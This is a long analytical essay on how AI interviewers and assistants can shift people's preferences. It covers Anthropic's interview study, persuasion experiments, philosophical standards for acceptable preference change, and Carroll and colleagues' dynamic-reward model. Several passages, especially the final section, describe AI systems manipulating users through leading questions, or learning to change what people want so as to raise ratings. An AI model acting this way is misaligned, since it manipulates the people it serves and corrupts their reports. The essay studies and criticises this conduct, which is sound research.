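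Rahman and colleagues suggest that all three models pushed in the same direction because they share a Western slant towards achievement and autonomy. This is plausible, but their evidence comes from other studies of what models write, and they didn't show that these conversations had this slant.

Participants gave no sign of noticing the shift. They rated all three models favourably, and their ratings did not reliably predict who had shifted. Respondents in *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), a study of AI interviews on public opinion, also rated the interviewer above the midpoint for impartiality. Such ratings show that people will accept an AI interviewer, but they are poor evidence that it did not influence their answers.

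### From e-mail to family time

Anthropic's 80,508 interviews are an example of such questioning outside an experiment. The interviewer asked people what they would have AI do if they could wave a magic wand, then followed up about their hopes. Through these questions, a wish to automate e-mail could become a wish for family time. In the published results, 18.8% of people mainly wanted to do better work, 13.5% wanted help managing their lives, and 11.1% wanted more time for family, friends and leisure.

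The change has at least three possible explanations. The follow-up may have uncovered the wish for family time or suggested it, or the sorting afterwards may have added it. Claude assigned each person only one main wish, although it could assign several worries and found an average of 2.3 per person. Someone who wanted both an empty inbox and free evenings could therefore be counted under only one of them.

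Two participants posted their conversations online. These conversations aren't a representative sample, but they show what the follow-up questions were like. In *Interview with Claude* (2025), a visual effects artist wishes for an assistant that plans ahead and furthers their interests and career. The interviewer asks what "larger hope" is behind this, and the artist mostly gives more examples, such as reminders, an up-to-date calendar and automatic grocery orders. When the interviewer then suggests that "the deeper goal is to free up mental bandwidth" for work that matters and asks whether that sounds right, the artist agrees.

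The interviewer supplied the deeper goal here, in words close to Anthropic's description of its "life management" category, which mentions "reducing mental burden". The artist agreed and then described how hard life is with ADHD and how much they wanted help, which the interviewer hadn't mentioned, so the guess was probably a good one. But the transcript would have looked almost as convincing if the artist had only said "yeah".

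People tend to say yes when an AI asks them to confirm its summary of their answers. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2026) ran a survey experiment with 1,800 people in which chatbots sorted free-text answers into categories, and some of the chatbots asked people to confirm the result. The chatbots categorized answers moderately well, but people's tendency to agree slightly increased the number of categories recorded by mistake.

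The second transcript, *anthropic research subject #80,508*, points the other way. A software developer wants help with research and planning for his side projects. The interviewer asks, "what does that free you up to actually do?", which assumes that the help is a means to something else. He replies that he wants to be the conductor of a symphony without having to play every instrument. The question therefore led to a wish about work, and he came up with the image himself, though the interviewer then kept returning to it. When he reread the conversation three months later, he was surprised by how little his views had changed. This would fit with the interview having uncovered a settled wish, but people rereading their own eloquent answers may also be inclined to stand by them.

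In *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions*, Cotter, De and Kumar (2026) object that Anthropic didn't publish the instructions that produced the follow-up questions. They also reject the idea that an interview extracts ready-made insights from people, which is close to rejecting the discovery assumption. They argue more broadly that an AI interviewer can't do what a human one does, since it has no life experience. That matters less here, because a human interviewer can also lead someone to state a deeper goal that came from the interviewer.

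A more specific worry is that the same model works at every stage. Anthropic says Claude drafts the questions, conducts the conversations and helps analyse the answers, while researchers refine and check its work. If Claude tends to treat time with family as a worthier wish than a tidy inbox, that tendency could affect the questions, the summaries it offers people and the final labels.

### An experiment that would separate the readings

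In Anthropic's study everyone had the same kind of interview, so there is no comparison group. A randomised version could ask everyone the magic-wand question and then assign each person no follow-up, a plain "why?", the question about a larger hope, or a question that leans towards work, such as "What would that let you achieve in your job?" Participants would then choose their main wish from Anthropic's nine categories, and choose again a month later without an interview. To check Claude's labels, human readers would label the conversations with the interviewer's side removed.

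| If the wish for family time was | Participants' choices straight afterwards | Their choices a month later | Claude's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered | Family time rises after "why?" and after the hope question, and the work question does little to reduce it | The rise remains | Match the participants' choices |
| Suggested | Choices follow the wording of the follow-up | The groups come back together, or stay apart if the suggestion stuck | Match the participants' choices |
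| Added by the classifier | About the same in every group | About the same in every group | Show more family time than participants chose |

The question that leans towards work is the most important part of the design. Suppose 30% of people choose family time with no follow-up and 45% choose it after the hope question. The hope question could have uncovered an existing wish or suggested a new one. Even if the gap lasts for a month, both explanations remain possible, because a suggested wish can last too. But if only 15% choose family time after the work question, people are evidently taking whatever the question suggests as their deeper wish. If the figure stays near 30%, it becomes more believable that the hope question uncovered a wish people already had.

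The real results would probably be mixed, with some people reminded of an old wish and others given a new one. Choosing from a list is also a form of elicitation and would influence the answers, but the list would be the same for every group. The follow-up a month later looks feasible, because Anthropic says in a privacy notice that it may link the answers of people who join more than one study to see how their views change.

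### Why the answers move

The simplest mechanism is salience. People answer based on what is on their mind, and a conversation makes some considerations more prominent than others. For example, a model can present both sides of the job dilemma but spend most of its words on the career. If salience causes the effect, it should fade when the subject changes, as it did in the values experiment.

Salience might also explain why opinions moved on immigration but not on tariffs. The immigration question refers to people who meet "certain requirements" but doesn't list them. An interview gives people time to think of requirements they would accept. Almost half of the supporters who were interviewed after answering the question mentioned the lack of a criminal record. Someone who pictures a law-abiding applicant may well give a warmer answer than someone who pictures nobody in particular. Austin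 and colleagues didn't test this guess, but they could by spelling out the requirements in the survey question.

Having to give reasons can change an answer even without an interviewer's influence, as the fixed "why?" seems to have done. People who have just chosen an answer tend to look for reasons that support it, and those reasons then make it seem stronger. In the choice blindness experiment, participants fluently explained why they had chosen faces they had actually rejected, so the reasons people give needn't have played any part in their original choice.

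Commitment, the wish to stay consistent with what one has already said, fits the evidence less well. On its own, it should make people repeat their first answer, but in the Ohio State and Houston experiment, people who discussed their answer with the AI changed it more often. They may have felt committed to their reasons instead. A person who said "agree" and then gave three arguments for it might feel that "strongly agree" is now the consistent answer.

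Anchoring needs a number, as in the pricing experiments where an arbitrary figure shifted what people would pay. It can hardly explain a wish for family time, but it matters when an AI system asks about a budget or a salary, because a question like "Would you go up to $400?" also suggests an answer.

People also adopt the AI's words. Rahman and colleagues compared each person's advice with the messages that person had received and with those the same model had sent someone else about the same dilemma. The advice shared 5 to 7 percentage points more of its vocabulary with the person's own conversation. People mostly reused individual words rather than copying phrases, since the longest shared run averaged only about a word and a half, ignoring common words such as "the". People who reused more of the model's language didn't shift their values detectably more. The reuse shows that the conversation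 entered people's reasoning, but not that it caused the shift in their values.

A student in Japan whom Anthropic interviewed had a similar worry about everyday use of Claude, saying that "even what I just said doesn't feel like my own opinion".

### Writing with an AI assistant

The evidence for an effect on attitudes is stronger when software supplies the words. Rahman and colleagues review two such studies. In the first, published in 2023, Maurice Jakesch and others had people write about a debated issue with an assistant that favoured one side. Both the text and the attitudes people reported afterwards leaned toward that side. In the second, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026 by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others, most participants were unaware of the influence, and warnings did not reduce it. The interactive assistant also changed attitudes more than the same suggestions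 did as fixed text.

In these studies the researchers biased the assistant on purpose, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how much a neutral interviewer would change people's answers. The studies are more relevant to systems that draft statements for people. Suppose a resident asks an assistant to turn a vague complaint about traffic into a comment for the council. The assistant drafts a comment calling for a congestion charge, and the resident changes a few words and approves it. The approval may be sincere, but the resident may have come to favour the charge only while editing the draft. Asking whether the comment reflects their view would not reveal this, because they would now favour the charge either way.

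Interaction doesn't always add to an AI's influence. Argyle et al. (2025) tested four kinds of persuasive AI, and all of them changed people's attitudes. But conversing with the AI or receiving a tailored message was not much more persuasive than reading a single generic message. The difference may be that a writing assistant gets people to produce the argument as their own, while a persuasive chatbot makes the argument for them. Comparing these studies can't settle the question, because they differ in many other ways.

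### How large and lasting the effects are

Some evidence suggests that AI often leaves people's preferences unchanged. *The What, When and Why of AI Use in Online Preference Elicitation* (Brooksby and Morozova, 2025) describes a trial in which people price lotteries, choose between earlier and later payments, or decide how to share money. Half of them can consult a language model. According to the trial's registration summary, offering the model did not substantially change people's measured preferences, except in tasks that people found less intuitive and tasks where the model could steer them to a particular number. For instance, someone pricing an even chance of winning $20 might learn from the model that the lottery is worth $10 on average, and type in 10.

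The pattern makes sense, because people are easiest to influence where they have no ready answer, but the trial is weak evidence that AI has little effect elsewhere. Brooksby and Morozova registered the summary a week before the trial's listed start date, and the entry links to no data or paper. They planned for 128 people in the lottery tasks and 100 in the sharing tasks, enough to detect differences of about half a standard deviation. The shifts in the values experiment were mostly smaller than that, and the 0.35 shift on immigration was only about 0.18 standard deviations, so a trial of this size could easily miss them. The model's role in the trial was also to answer people's questions, not to interview them.

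*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested an AI instructed either to strengthen or to weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, with no sign of strengthening. This seems to conflict with the finding that interviews make people slightly more extreme, though both could be true, because a person can choose "strongly agree" while feeling less sure. Still, the shift towards the extremes in the Ohio State and Houston experiment was so slight that it may not replicate.

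Shifts seem to last longer when the AI is trying to persuade. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Yue Teng and others in which a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgments did so for two weeks after a five-minute conversation. In Rahman and colleagues' own study, neutral conversations had no detectable effect on average value priorities by the next task. They leave open whether shifts would build up or wear off with repeated use, and whether people would shift more when the dilemma is their own.

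A temporary shift is fairly easy to deal with when a system is building a lasting record of someone's values. Rahman and colleagues recommend asking before the conversation starts, using a separate method, or asking again later. An agent that acts immediately is less able to wait. If it discusses a trip with a traveller and books the flight in the same conversation, a preference that lasts ten minutes can still determine which ticket the traveller gets.

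## When a changed preference is a distorted one

Any way of asking people what they want has some influence on the answer, if only by bringing one consideration to mind before another. Requiring AI systems to leave people's preferences exactly as they were would therefore rule out elicitation. It would also be odd, since friends, teachers and books change what people want too, and people are often glad of it. Deciding which changes are acceptable is harder.

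Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several standards, and three invented cases help to test them.

A pianist took lessons at eight because her parents made her. She found two years of scales dull and would have stopped if they had let her. At twenty she loves music and plays every day.

A man installs a video app to pass the time on the bus, and the app learns which clips keep him watching. A year later he watches for four hours a night and has stopped seeing his friends. He says watching is the best part of his day and he does not want to cut down.

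A cleaner wanted to be a nurse when she left school, but she had a child to look after and couldn't afford the training. After ten years of cleaning offices, she says that nursing was never for her and that all she wants from work is a shorter commute.

Most people would probably accept the pianist's change and distrust the viewer's. They would also feel that something has gone wrong for the cleaner, though they might struggle to say what.

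| A change is acceptable if | Pianist | Viewer | Cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|
| It matches the baseline | No | No | Yes, since no AI system caused it |
| The earlier self approves | No | No | No |
| The later self approves | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A fully informed self would want it | Probably | Unclear | Possibly |
| It came about by a fair process | Only with an exception for children | No | No, though nobody manipulated her |

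### What would have happened anyway

Kanwal and Tran propose giving an AI system a budget for moving people's preferences away from their baseline, which is the course those preferences would have taken without the system's influence. They also propose limiting how fast the system may move them.

By this standard, the viewer's habit is a distortion, because without the app he would have gone on seeing his friends. But the pianist's love of music is then a distortion too, because she would never have developed it without the lessons. The standard is wrong about the pianist because a baseline shows how much someone has changed, but not whether the change was good.

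Kanwal and Tran allow the baseline to vary with the setting. For education, they suggest a human tutor as a possible baseline, instead of no teaching. The pianist's changed preference then no longer counts as distorted, but only because somebody has already decided that a human tutor's influence is acceptable. If the baseline for the viewer were a typical rival app, his habit would not count as distorted either.

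The cleaner's case is a bigger problem for the standard. Suppose a careers service has an AI system interview her. If the system records her wish for a shorter journey and finds her a cleaning job nearby, it hasn't changed her preferences. If it mentions a funded nursing course with childcare, and she starts to want a place on it, the system has used some of its budget for changing preferences. Kanwal and Tran concede that a no-intervention baseline is not enough where people's existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction. This exception is large, because it covers many of the people a good adviser could help most. Baselines are still useful for measuring how much a system has changed someone's preferences, which we need to know before judging the change.

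### The earlier self and the later self

One could leave the judgment to the person, but the person before the change and the person after it may disagree.

Asking whether the earlier self would have approved of the change gives the expected answer for the viewer and the cleaner. Before he installed the app, the viewer would have been appalled to hear how he would spend his evenings, and the cleaner at eighteen would have been sorry to hear what became of her plans. The test fails for the pianist, because the child objected to lessons without knowing what it is like to love music. It would also count against a friendship that cured someone's prejudices, if the earlier, prejudiced self would have objected to it. And it is right about the cleaner only by luck, because if she had grown up expecting to clean offices, her earlier self would have had no higher hopes and no reason to object.

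Approval by the later self gives the right answer for the pianist, but the viewer and the cleaner also pass, since both now defend what they want. The influence being judged has also shaped the judgment of the person asked to approve it. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, gives an extreme case. Anyone able to brainwash a person into caring only about paperclips could probably also make that person see the brainwashing as "seeing the light". Regret is more informative than approval, because someone who regrets a change does so despite having been through it. But regret can come late. Kanwal and Tran, who also propose a later-approval test, note that its result depends on the date chosen. The viewer may defend his habit after one year and regret it after five.

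Combining the two tests doesn't help. The pianist fails if both selves have to approve, and the viewer passes if either will do.

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices put the chooser in this position from the start. Her main realistic example is becoming a parent, and her fanciful one is becoming a vampire. People can't know beforehand what the new life will be like, and it will change what they care about. Friends who are already vampires may recommend it warmly, but they judge it by the preferences they have as vampires. Paul suggests that people can instead decide according to whether they want to discover who they would become. That is a reasonable way for an adult to think about having a child, but it offers less guidance to a system deciding whether to influence someone else, and the viewer never chose to find out how the app would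 change him.

Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes weighing the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves, rather as one might combine those of a group. Suppose the child rates piano lessons at 2 out of 10 and free afternoons at 6, while the adult rates them at 9 and 4. If the adult's ratings have weight w and the child's have weight 1 − w, the totals are

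lessons: 2(1 − w) + 9w = 2 + 7w

free afternoons: 6(1 − w) + 4w = 6 − 2w

The lessons come out ahead whenever w is above 4/9, or about 0.44, so equal weights favour them. That seems sensible, but equal weights could also favour the viewer's clips. Before the app, he might have rated evenings of clips at 2 and evenings with friends at 6, and now he rates them at 9 and 4. Giving his present self less weight because the app distorted his preferences requires some other standard to identify the distortion. The sum also assumes that the adult's points are worth as much as the child's, which their choices alone can't establish. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) adds that dividing people into time-slices ignores the practical unity that makes each of them one person.

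### Hopes that shrink to fit

Philosophers would call the cleaner's wish an adaptive preference. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* defines these as preferences formed in response to circumstances and opportunities, typically when people scale back their desires to what is likely or at least possible.

Jon Elster explained what is wrong with adaptive preferences through the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox's opinion of the grapes changed only because they were out of reach, through a process he neither noticed nor controlled. Elster concluded that such preferences are not autonomous. He contrasted them with preferences formed by character planning, in which people deliberately train themselves to want what they can have. For example, a runner who ruins her knee can take up swimming and work at enjoying it without fooling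 herself.

On Elster's account, whether the cleaner's preference is distorted depends on how she came to have it. She may have weighed up the training and concluded that she would rather have the time with her child. Or she may have stopped wanting to be a nurse because the desire was painful, and now remember the idea as one she never liked. She would give an interviewer the same answer in either case.

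Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum worry more about deprivation than about self-deception. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, which applies the debate to young people who had rejected higher education, describes their concern as self-abnegation. People who have learned to expect little may be satisfied with little, and a government that judges need by satisfaction will then conclude that they need nothing. Sen and Nussbaum would look instead at people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, argues that some existing preferences are "actually bad bases for social policy". Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, points out that AI systems that learn from preferences face the same difficulty, because people may have adapted those preferences to constrained circumstances.

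The obvious objection is that this is paternalistic. The cleaner knows her own life, and it is insulting for a philosopher or a piece of software to tell her she doesn't really want what she says she wants. Everybody's wishes have adapted to something, and the Stoics thought it wise to fit one's desires to the world. Breakey observes that few commentators would dismiss adaptive preferences altogether.

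Defenders of the capability approach reply that they want to give people more options, which they remain free to turn down. Someone who fasts goes without food, as someone who starves does, but has the option to eat. The careers service can tell the cleaner about the funded course and accept her answer if she says no. It can also follow her request for a shorter journey without taking her contentment as evidence that life has treated her fairly.

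This answers most of the objection, but some paternalism remains. A service with a fixed budget may have to choose between nursing places that nobody has requested and bus routes that many people have requested. To choose, it needs a view about which options people ought to have. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that every attempt to sort distorted preferences from sound ones relies on such judgments, about human flourishing or authenticity, which don't come from the preferences themselves. That seems right, and it applies to Elster too, since his test assumes that a preference ought to be autonomous.

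### What a fully informed person would want

A popular way to avoid imposing anyone else's values is to appeal to what the person herself would want if she were better informed. Norlin (1995), reviewing a paper by Connie Rosati, explains the full-information account, on which a person's good is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully grasped, in thought and imagination, her situation and the ways her life might go. As a standard for influence, this account would accept changes that bring people's preferences closer to what they would want if fully informed.

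The pianist probably passes, because a child who understood what music would come to mean to her might have asked for the lessons. The viewer is harder to judge. He might give up the app if he learned how it selects clips and vividly remembered his evenings with friends, or he might know all this and still prefer the clips. Carlsmith imagines a bliss-producing machine whose users regularly come to see time in it as the highest good. Being fully informed seems to require knowing what the machine is like, but finding out may itself change a person's values.

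The relevant facts for the cleaner include the cost of training. Her informed self might advise her to forget about nursing, since wanting it would only make her miserable. Her lowered hopes can therefore meet the standard without anyone having made a mistake, because correcting false beliefs about her circumstances doesn't change the circumstances themselves.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard informed preferences as a partial solution, which works when people change their minds through learning or reflection. But people also drift into different preferences, adapt to oppressive surroundings, or deliberately adopt a new way of life, and their later preferences needn't be better informed than their earlier ones.

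David Sobel doubted in 1994 that any single self could have all the information required to compare two lives fairly, because it would have to know what living each one is like. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs two ways it might try to learn this. In the serial version, the informed self lives one life after another and remembers them all, so it can never know what a quiet village life is like for someone who has known nothing else. In the amnesia version, it forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end. It then has several verdicts, each reached while living a different life, and no obvious way to reconcile them.

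Gwern replies that Sobel demands an adviser who never errs, which no moral theory could provide. Other defenders require less information, or argue that people can judge a life well without having lived it. One commenter on Gwern's essay would accept that some lives are incomparable, just as some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. These replies are good enough for an AI adviser, which only has to leave people better informed. But they also weaken the standard, because two well-informed versions of the viewer could disagree about the app, and the account gives no way to decide which to follow.

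Rosati asked why a person should defer to such a self at all. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, summarises Rosati's complaint that the account identifies people with their current motives, although they may hold ideals that conflict with those motives. The viewer may crave the clips and still think he ought to be a more attentive friend. More information would not turn his cravings into that ideal. Beaulieu answers that a person's ideals are among their motives too, which is plausible but leaves open how much an ideal should count against a nightly craving.

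Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, adds the practical limit that my informed self can reasonably want me to want something only if it could reliably convey the relevant information to me. No one can explain to a bored eight-year-old what she will hear at twenty in a late Beethoven sonata. An AI system would face the same difficulty if it claimed that, on reflection, she would want something for reasons she could never follow.

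Carlsmith's objection would remain even if all the information were available. Some mistakes are easy to correct with facts, such as reaching for a glass of petrol thinking it is gin. But people's values also conflict with one another, and facts alone don't resolve those conflicts. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or bad logic, yet regularly turns altruists into egoists. It is hard to say whether an altruist's ideal self should read it, because the book looks like brainwashing to the altruist before reading it and like insight afterwards.

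Someone has to choose the procedure, including what the ideal self reads, in what order, and how it weighs consistency against strong intuitions. People may be torn about that too, and leaving the choice to their ideal selves is circular, like using the best voting system to choose the best voting system. The philosopher David Enoch, quoted by a commenter on Gwern's essay, explains the problem by comparison with a watch. Checking a watch's batteries makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, there would be nothing to check. Likewise, if my ideal self's wishes are what make something good for me, no independent fact can show that I idealised correctly.

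Carlsmith concludes that people must sometimes create their values by choosing, and that their idealised selves are advisers whose authority they can accept or refuse. He allows that different procedures may agree on a good deal, since hardly any of a person's plausible ideal selves would devote their lives to eating bricks. Where the procedures disagree, the construction view applies more widely than the experiments on bets and prices suggested, because even unlimited time to think might not uncover an existing preference. An AI system that works out what the viewer "would really want" has to choose one of these procedures for him, and the answer may depend as much on that choice as on him.

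### Persuasion, manipulation and education

Under another standard, whether an influence is acceptable depends on how it changed the preference. People must have been able to know what was affecting them and to refuse it without serious consequences, and the influence must have been one that would have worked less well if the case for changing had been bad.

These conditions match the main philosophical accounts of manipulation. In rational persuasion, one person offers another reasons and leaves them to judge. In coercion, the pressure is too strong for anyone to be expected to refuse. Philosophers usually think manipulation is neither, but *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) reports no agreed definition. Some philosophers define it as influence that bypasses reason. That covers subliminal advertising, but if any appeal to emotion counts as bypassing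 reason, it also covers graphic warnings about smoking, which few people find manipulative. Others define it as trickery that leads someone into a false belief, an inappropriate emotion or misplaced attention. That covers Iago in *Othello*, but not nagging or peer pressure, which their targets can plainly see. A third group defines it as pressure short of coercion, which includes nagging and peer pressure but leaves out trickery like Iago's.

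A workable definition of manipulation by AI systems is changing what someone wants or chooses through trickery or pressure, either by design or because the influencer doesn't care whether the method gives the person good reasons. The part about not caring comes from philosopher Michael Klenk, who treats manipulation as a kind of negligence. Some philosophers think no definition can cover every case, and this one will miss some.

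The viewer's habit fails the process standard on every count. He didn't know what the app was selecting for, it became steadily harder to put down, and it would have kept him watching whether or not the clips were worth his time. His defence of the habit doesn't change this. But if he had known how the app worked, could easily have stopped, and had still chosen to watch for four hours a night, his choice would meet the standard, even if it saddened his friends.

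The pianist's case is less straightforward. Her parents were open about the lessons, but an eight-year-old can't do much to resist, and she couldn't yet assess the reasons for practising scales. Most schooling has the same features. Unlike persuasion, education begins before the pupil can judge the case for it. It is acceptable because a good education increases the pupil's ability to judge, and to disagree with her teachers. By sixteen the pianist could have stopped, knowing what she was giving up.

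This exception applies only to children, even when manipulating someone else would have good results. The encyclopedia describes a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that opens up careers and sharpens her capacity for self-criticism. The student may end up more autonomous overall, but the teacher would still have done better to persuade her. Similarly, the expectation that adults will be grateful later doesn't excuse an AI system that tricks them in an interview.

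Nobody manipulated the cleaner, but if she came to think less of nursing only because she couldn't afford the training, her change of preference wasn't responsive to reasons. A careers system that asked her openly what she wanted, put no pressure on her and acted on the answer would still meet all three conditions, and her lowered hopes would stay the same. The process standard is the best of the five for judging an interviewer's own influence, but it must be combined with a separate judgment about the options people had before the interview began.

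### The interviewer's choice of question

An interviewer's questions direct attention, even though they give no reasons and so aren't persuasion in the usual sense. The philosopher Robert Noggle held that manipulation can work by producing faults in people, such as excessive attention to something less relevant to the choice at hand. On that view, an interviewer can manipulate people without telling them anything false, by asking three questions about salary and none about hours. The encyclopedia raises a similar worry about nutrition labels, where the choice of what to print may alone lead shoppers to think about health instead of taste.

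The interviewer has to ask about something first, and every question has some influence, but this doesn't excuse picking a question for the answer it will produce. The encyclopedia gives the example of a crowded subway train, where passengers can't help bumping into one another. A man on his way to a job interview uses the crush to knock a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. He is still to blame, even though some bumping was inevitable.

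Anthropic's interviewer asked people what larger hope lay behind their first wish. Such a question can be fair because people can see it, decline it, and judge whether what it brings to mind is relevant. The same words would be manipulative if a company had chosen them because answers about family make good publicity. Suggesting the deeper goal and asking whether it sounds right is riskier, since agreeing is easier than thinking of an alternative.

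It is hard to judge a question by its motive when the interviewer is a machine that may have no motives. An algorithm that tries many versions of a question and keeps whichever gets the most engagement can arrive at tactics we would call manipulative in a person. Some philosophers say that manipulation doesn't require intent, and others that machines only do something like it. Klenk's negligence account is more useful here, because outsiders can check what the developers selected the questions for. If the developers rewarded the interviewer only for satisfied users, the reward did not favor questions that help people think above those that merely please them.

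Alan Strudler says manipulation works only because the person is unaware of how it works. This suggests a further check, in which the interviewer explains why it is asking a question and sees whether the answer changes. The check won't detect open pressure, but it suits questions well. The cleaner will probably mention the journey when asked what would make her working day easier, but she may mention nursing when asked what she would do if someone paid for her training. Neither question is neutral, so a fair interviewer would ask both and explain why. It would also have to tell her whether money for training is available, because the second question could otherwise revive a hope that the service can't meet.

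## Why a system that learns preferences may gain by changing them

Suppose the careers service trains its AI interviewer to maximise the ratings that clients give the jobs it finds them. The interviewer can earn higher ratings by finding better jobs or by asking questions that lead clients to want the jobs it already has. If leading questions raise the ratings, training will tend to produce an interviewer that asks them, even if nobody at the service intends this.

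Most value learning methods can't represent a system changing what a person wants, because they describe the person by one reward function that stays the same whatever the system does. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proposes a model, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), in which the system's actions can change what a person wants as well as the world around them. An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of an agent making a series of decisions that each affect the situation it faces next.

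### A reward function that can change

A DR-MDP has five parts.

| Symbol | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| S | All the states the outside world can be in; s is one of them |
| A | All the actions the system can take; a is one of them |
| Θ (capital theta) | All the states of mind the person can be in; θ is one of them |
| T | The transition function, which gives the chance of each next state and each next state of mind, given the present ones and the system's action |
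| R with the subscript θ | The reward function of a person in state of mind θ, which gives a number to each action and its result |

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the transition function T describes only how the outside world changes, and there is a single reward function R. Here T also describes how the person's state of mind changes, and the person has a different reward function in each state of mind. Each function can rate any action, including one that would happen only when the person is in another state of mind. For example, a sober person can rate what a friend might do for them when they are drunk.

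A state of mind includes moods and beliefs as well as preferences. Carroll and colleagues admit that it would be strange to say someone's reward function has changed because they have just eaten breakfast and don't want another. They use the broad definition because existing reward-learning methods can't reliably tell a changed preference from a changed mood or a new belief.

A policy is a rule for what the system does in each situation, and the horizon is the number of steps over which it adds up rewards.

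### Ten evenings

An assistant on Ruth's phone suggests either a walk or a feed of short videos each evening for ten evenings, and she always accepts. At first she rates walking 6 and scrolling 4. After one evening of scrolling, her ratings change permanently, to 2 for walking and 9 for scrolling. Without the assistant, she would have kept taking walks.

| Ratings used | Ten evenings of walking | Ten evenings of scrolling |
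|---|---|---|
| Those Ruth holds at the start | 10 × 6 = 60 | 10 × 4 = 40 |
| Those she holds on each evening | 10 × 6 = 60 | 4 + 9 × 9 = 85 |
| Those she holds at the end | 10 × 6 = 60 | 10 × 9 = 90 |

Walking scores 60 by all three sets of ratings because it doesn't change Ruth's ratings. Scrolling scores lower than walking by her initial ratings and higher by the other two. An assistant that maximises the ratings Ruth holds on each evening will choose scrolling, which scores 2 points less than walking on the first evening and 3 points more on each of the other nine.

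Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous when no policy is best by every set of ratings the person could come to hold. Ruth's case is ambiguous in this sense because the assistant should always suggest walking by her original ratings, but by her changed ratings ten walks are worth only 20 points and ten evenings of scrolling are worth 90.

If the two activities are swapped, Ruth starts out rating scrolling 6 and walking 4, and after one walk she rates scrolling 2 and walking 9. Every total stays the same, but the 85 and the 90 now reflect her discovery of how much she enjoys walking. Most people would welcome this change and regret the original one. Yet any calculation that uses only these numbers and supports the walks must also support the scrolling in the original case.

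Carroll and colleagues make this argument with two invented people, Bob and Diana. An AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories until he believes them and wants to see more. An AI trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and she is later glad of the nudges. At first, both rate inaction at 10 and the system's influence at −100. Afterward, both rate inaction at −100 and the influence at 100. The researchers are not certain that the trainer should nudge Diana, since she may have good reason to want to be left alone. But if the right answer differs between the two cases, it can't be derived from their mathematical structure, which is the same in both.

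The numbers leave out whatever makes the cases different, such as whether Ruth knew what the videos would do to her and could easily have refused them. A developer could add such facts to the model, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could collect all the relevant ones, especially for a system that deals with every part of people's lives. The developer would also have to decide beforehand which facts make a change acceptable, which is the ethical question the calculation was supposed to avoid.

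A more technical reply is to treat Ruth's ratings as part of the state of the world and go back to a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues prove that this works for any way of scoring a whole course of events. They include the full history in the state and give the entire score as reward at the last step. Someone still has to choose how to score the course of events.

### Eight ways to choose whose ratings count

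Carroll and colleagues compare eight scoring methods, which they call objectives. The table shows how each applies to the original version of Ruth's case, in which she starts out preferring walks.

| Objective | Ratings it uses | What the assistant suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Those Ruth holds at the start | Walking, 60 to 40 |
| Real-time reward | Those she holds on each evening | Scrolling, 85 to 60 |
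| Final reward | Those she holds at the end | Scrolling, 90 to 60 |
| Myopic reward | Tonight's, ignoring all later evenings | Walking, 6 to 4 |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have held without the assistant | Walking, 60 to 40 |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she holds on each evening, provided the assistant doesn't alter how they develop | Walking, the only option allowed |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer has picked as correct | Depends on the set |
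| ParetoUD | Every set she could come to hold | Walking |

In the swapped version, "walking" and "scrolling" trade places throughout. The system now gets Ruth out for walks under the real-time and final objectives, and leaves her on the sofa under five others. For anyone who welcomes the change to walking and regrets the change to scrolling, seven of the eight objectives are right in one version and wrong in the other. The privileged objective can be right in both, but only if the designer picks Ruth's original ratings in one and her changed ratings in the other.

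The real-time objective scores each evening by the ratings the person holds that evening. This appeals to many people because the person is the one living through it. But the objective can favour a change that the person would oppose both before and after it happens. Suppose someone rates being left alone at 5 and using an intrusive app at 0, and using the app raises those ratings to 25 and 20. Both before and after the change, they rate being left alone 5 points higher. Over ten evenings, being left alone scores 50, while using the app scores 0 on the first evening and 20 on each of the other nine, for a total of 180. A defender could say that the person is happier with the app. That assumes a 20 given after the change means more satisfaction than a 5 given before it, but the app may only have made the person rate more generously. Carroll and colleagues would side with the person, who prefers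 being left alone both before and after the change.

The final objective relies on hindsight, on the grounds that people usually refine their views over time. It gives a system even more reason to influence people because it ignores any objection they had at the start. In Ruth's case, it favours scrolling even over a single evening, because she would rate scrolling at 9 by the end of an evening spent scrolling, but would rate a walk at only 6 by the end of an evening spent walking.

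Using only Ruth's initial ratings seems to remove the incentive to influence her, since changing her mind can no longer raise the score. But the system then keeps serving whatever she wanted when it learned those ratings. If it learned them after her first evening of scrolling, it would recommend scrolling from then on. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns, although he might have come to question them later.

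The initial objective can even lead a system to change someone's preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but will hate it once he becomes one. An assistant that serves his initial ambition will push him to become a poet and remain one, although he then rates every day of it at −10. The real-time objective, which did badly in the scrolling example, would not push him to become a poet.

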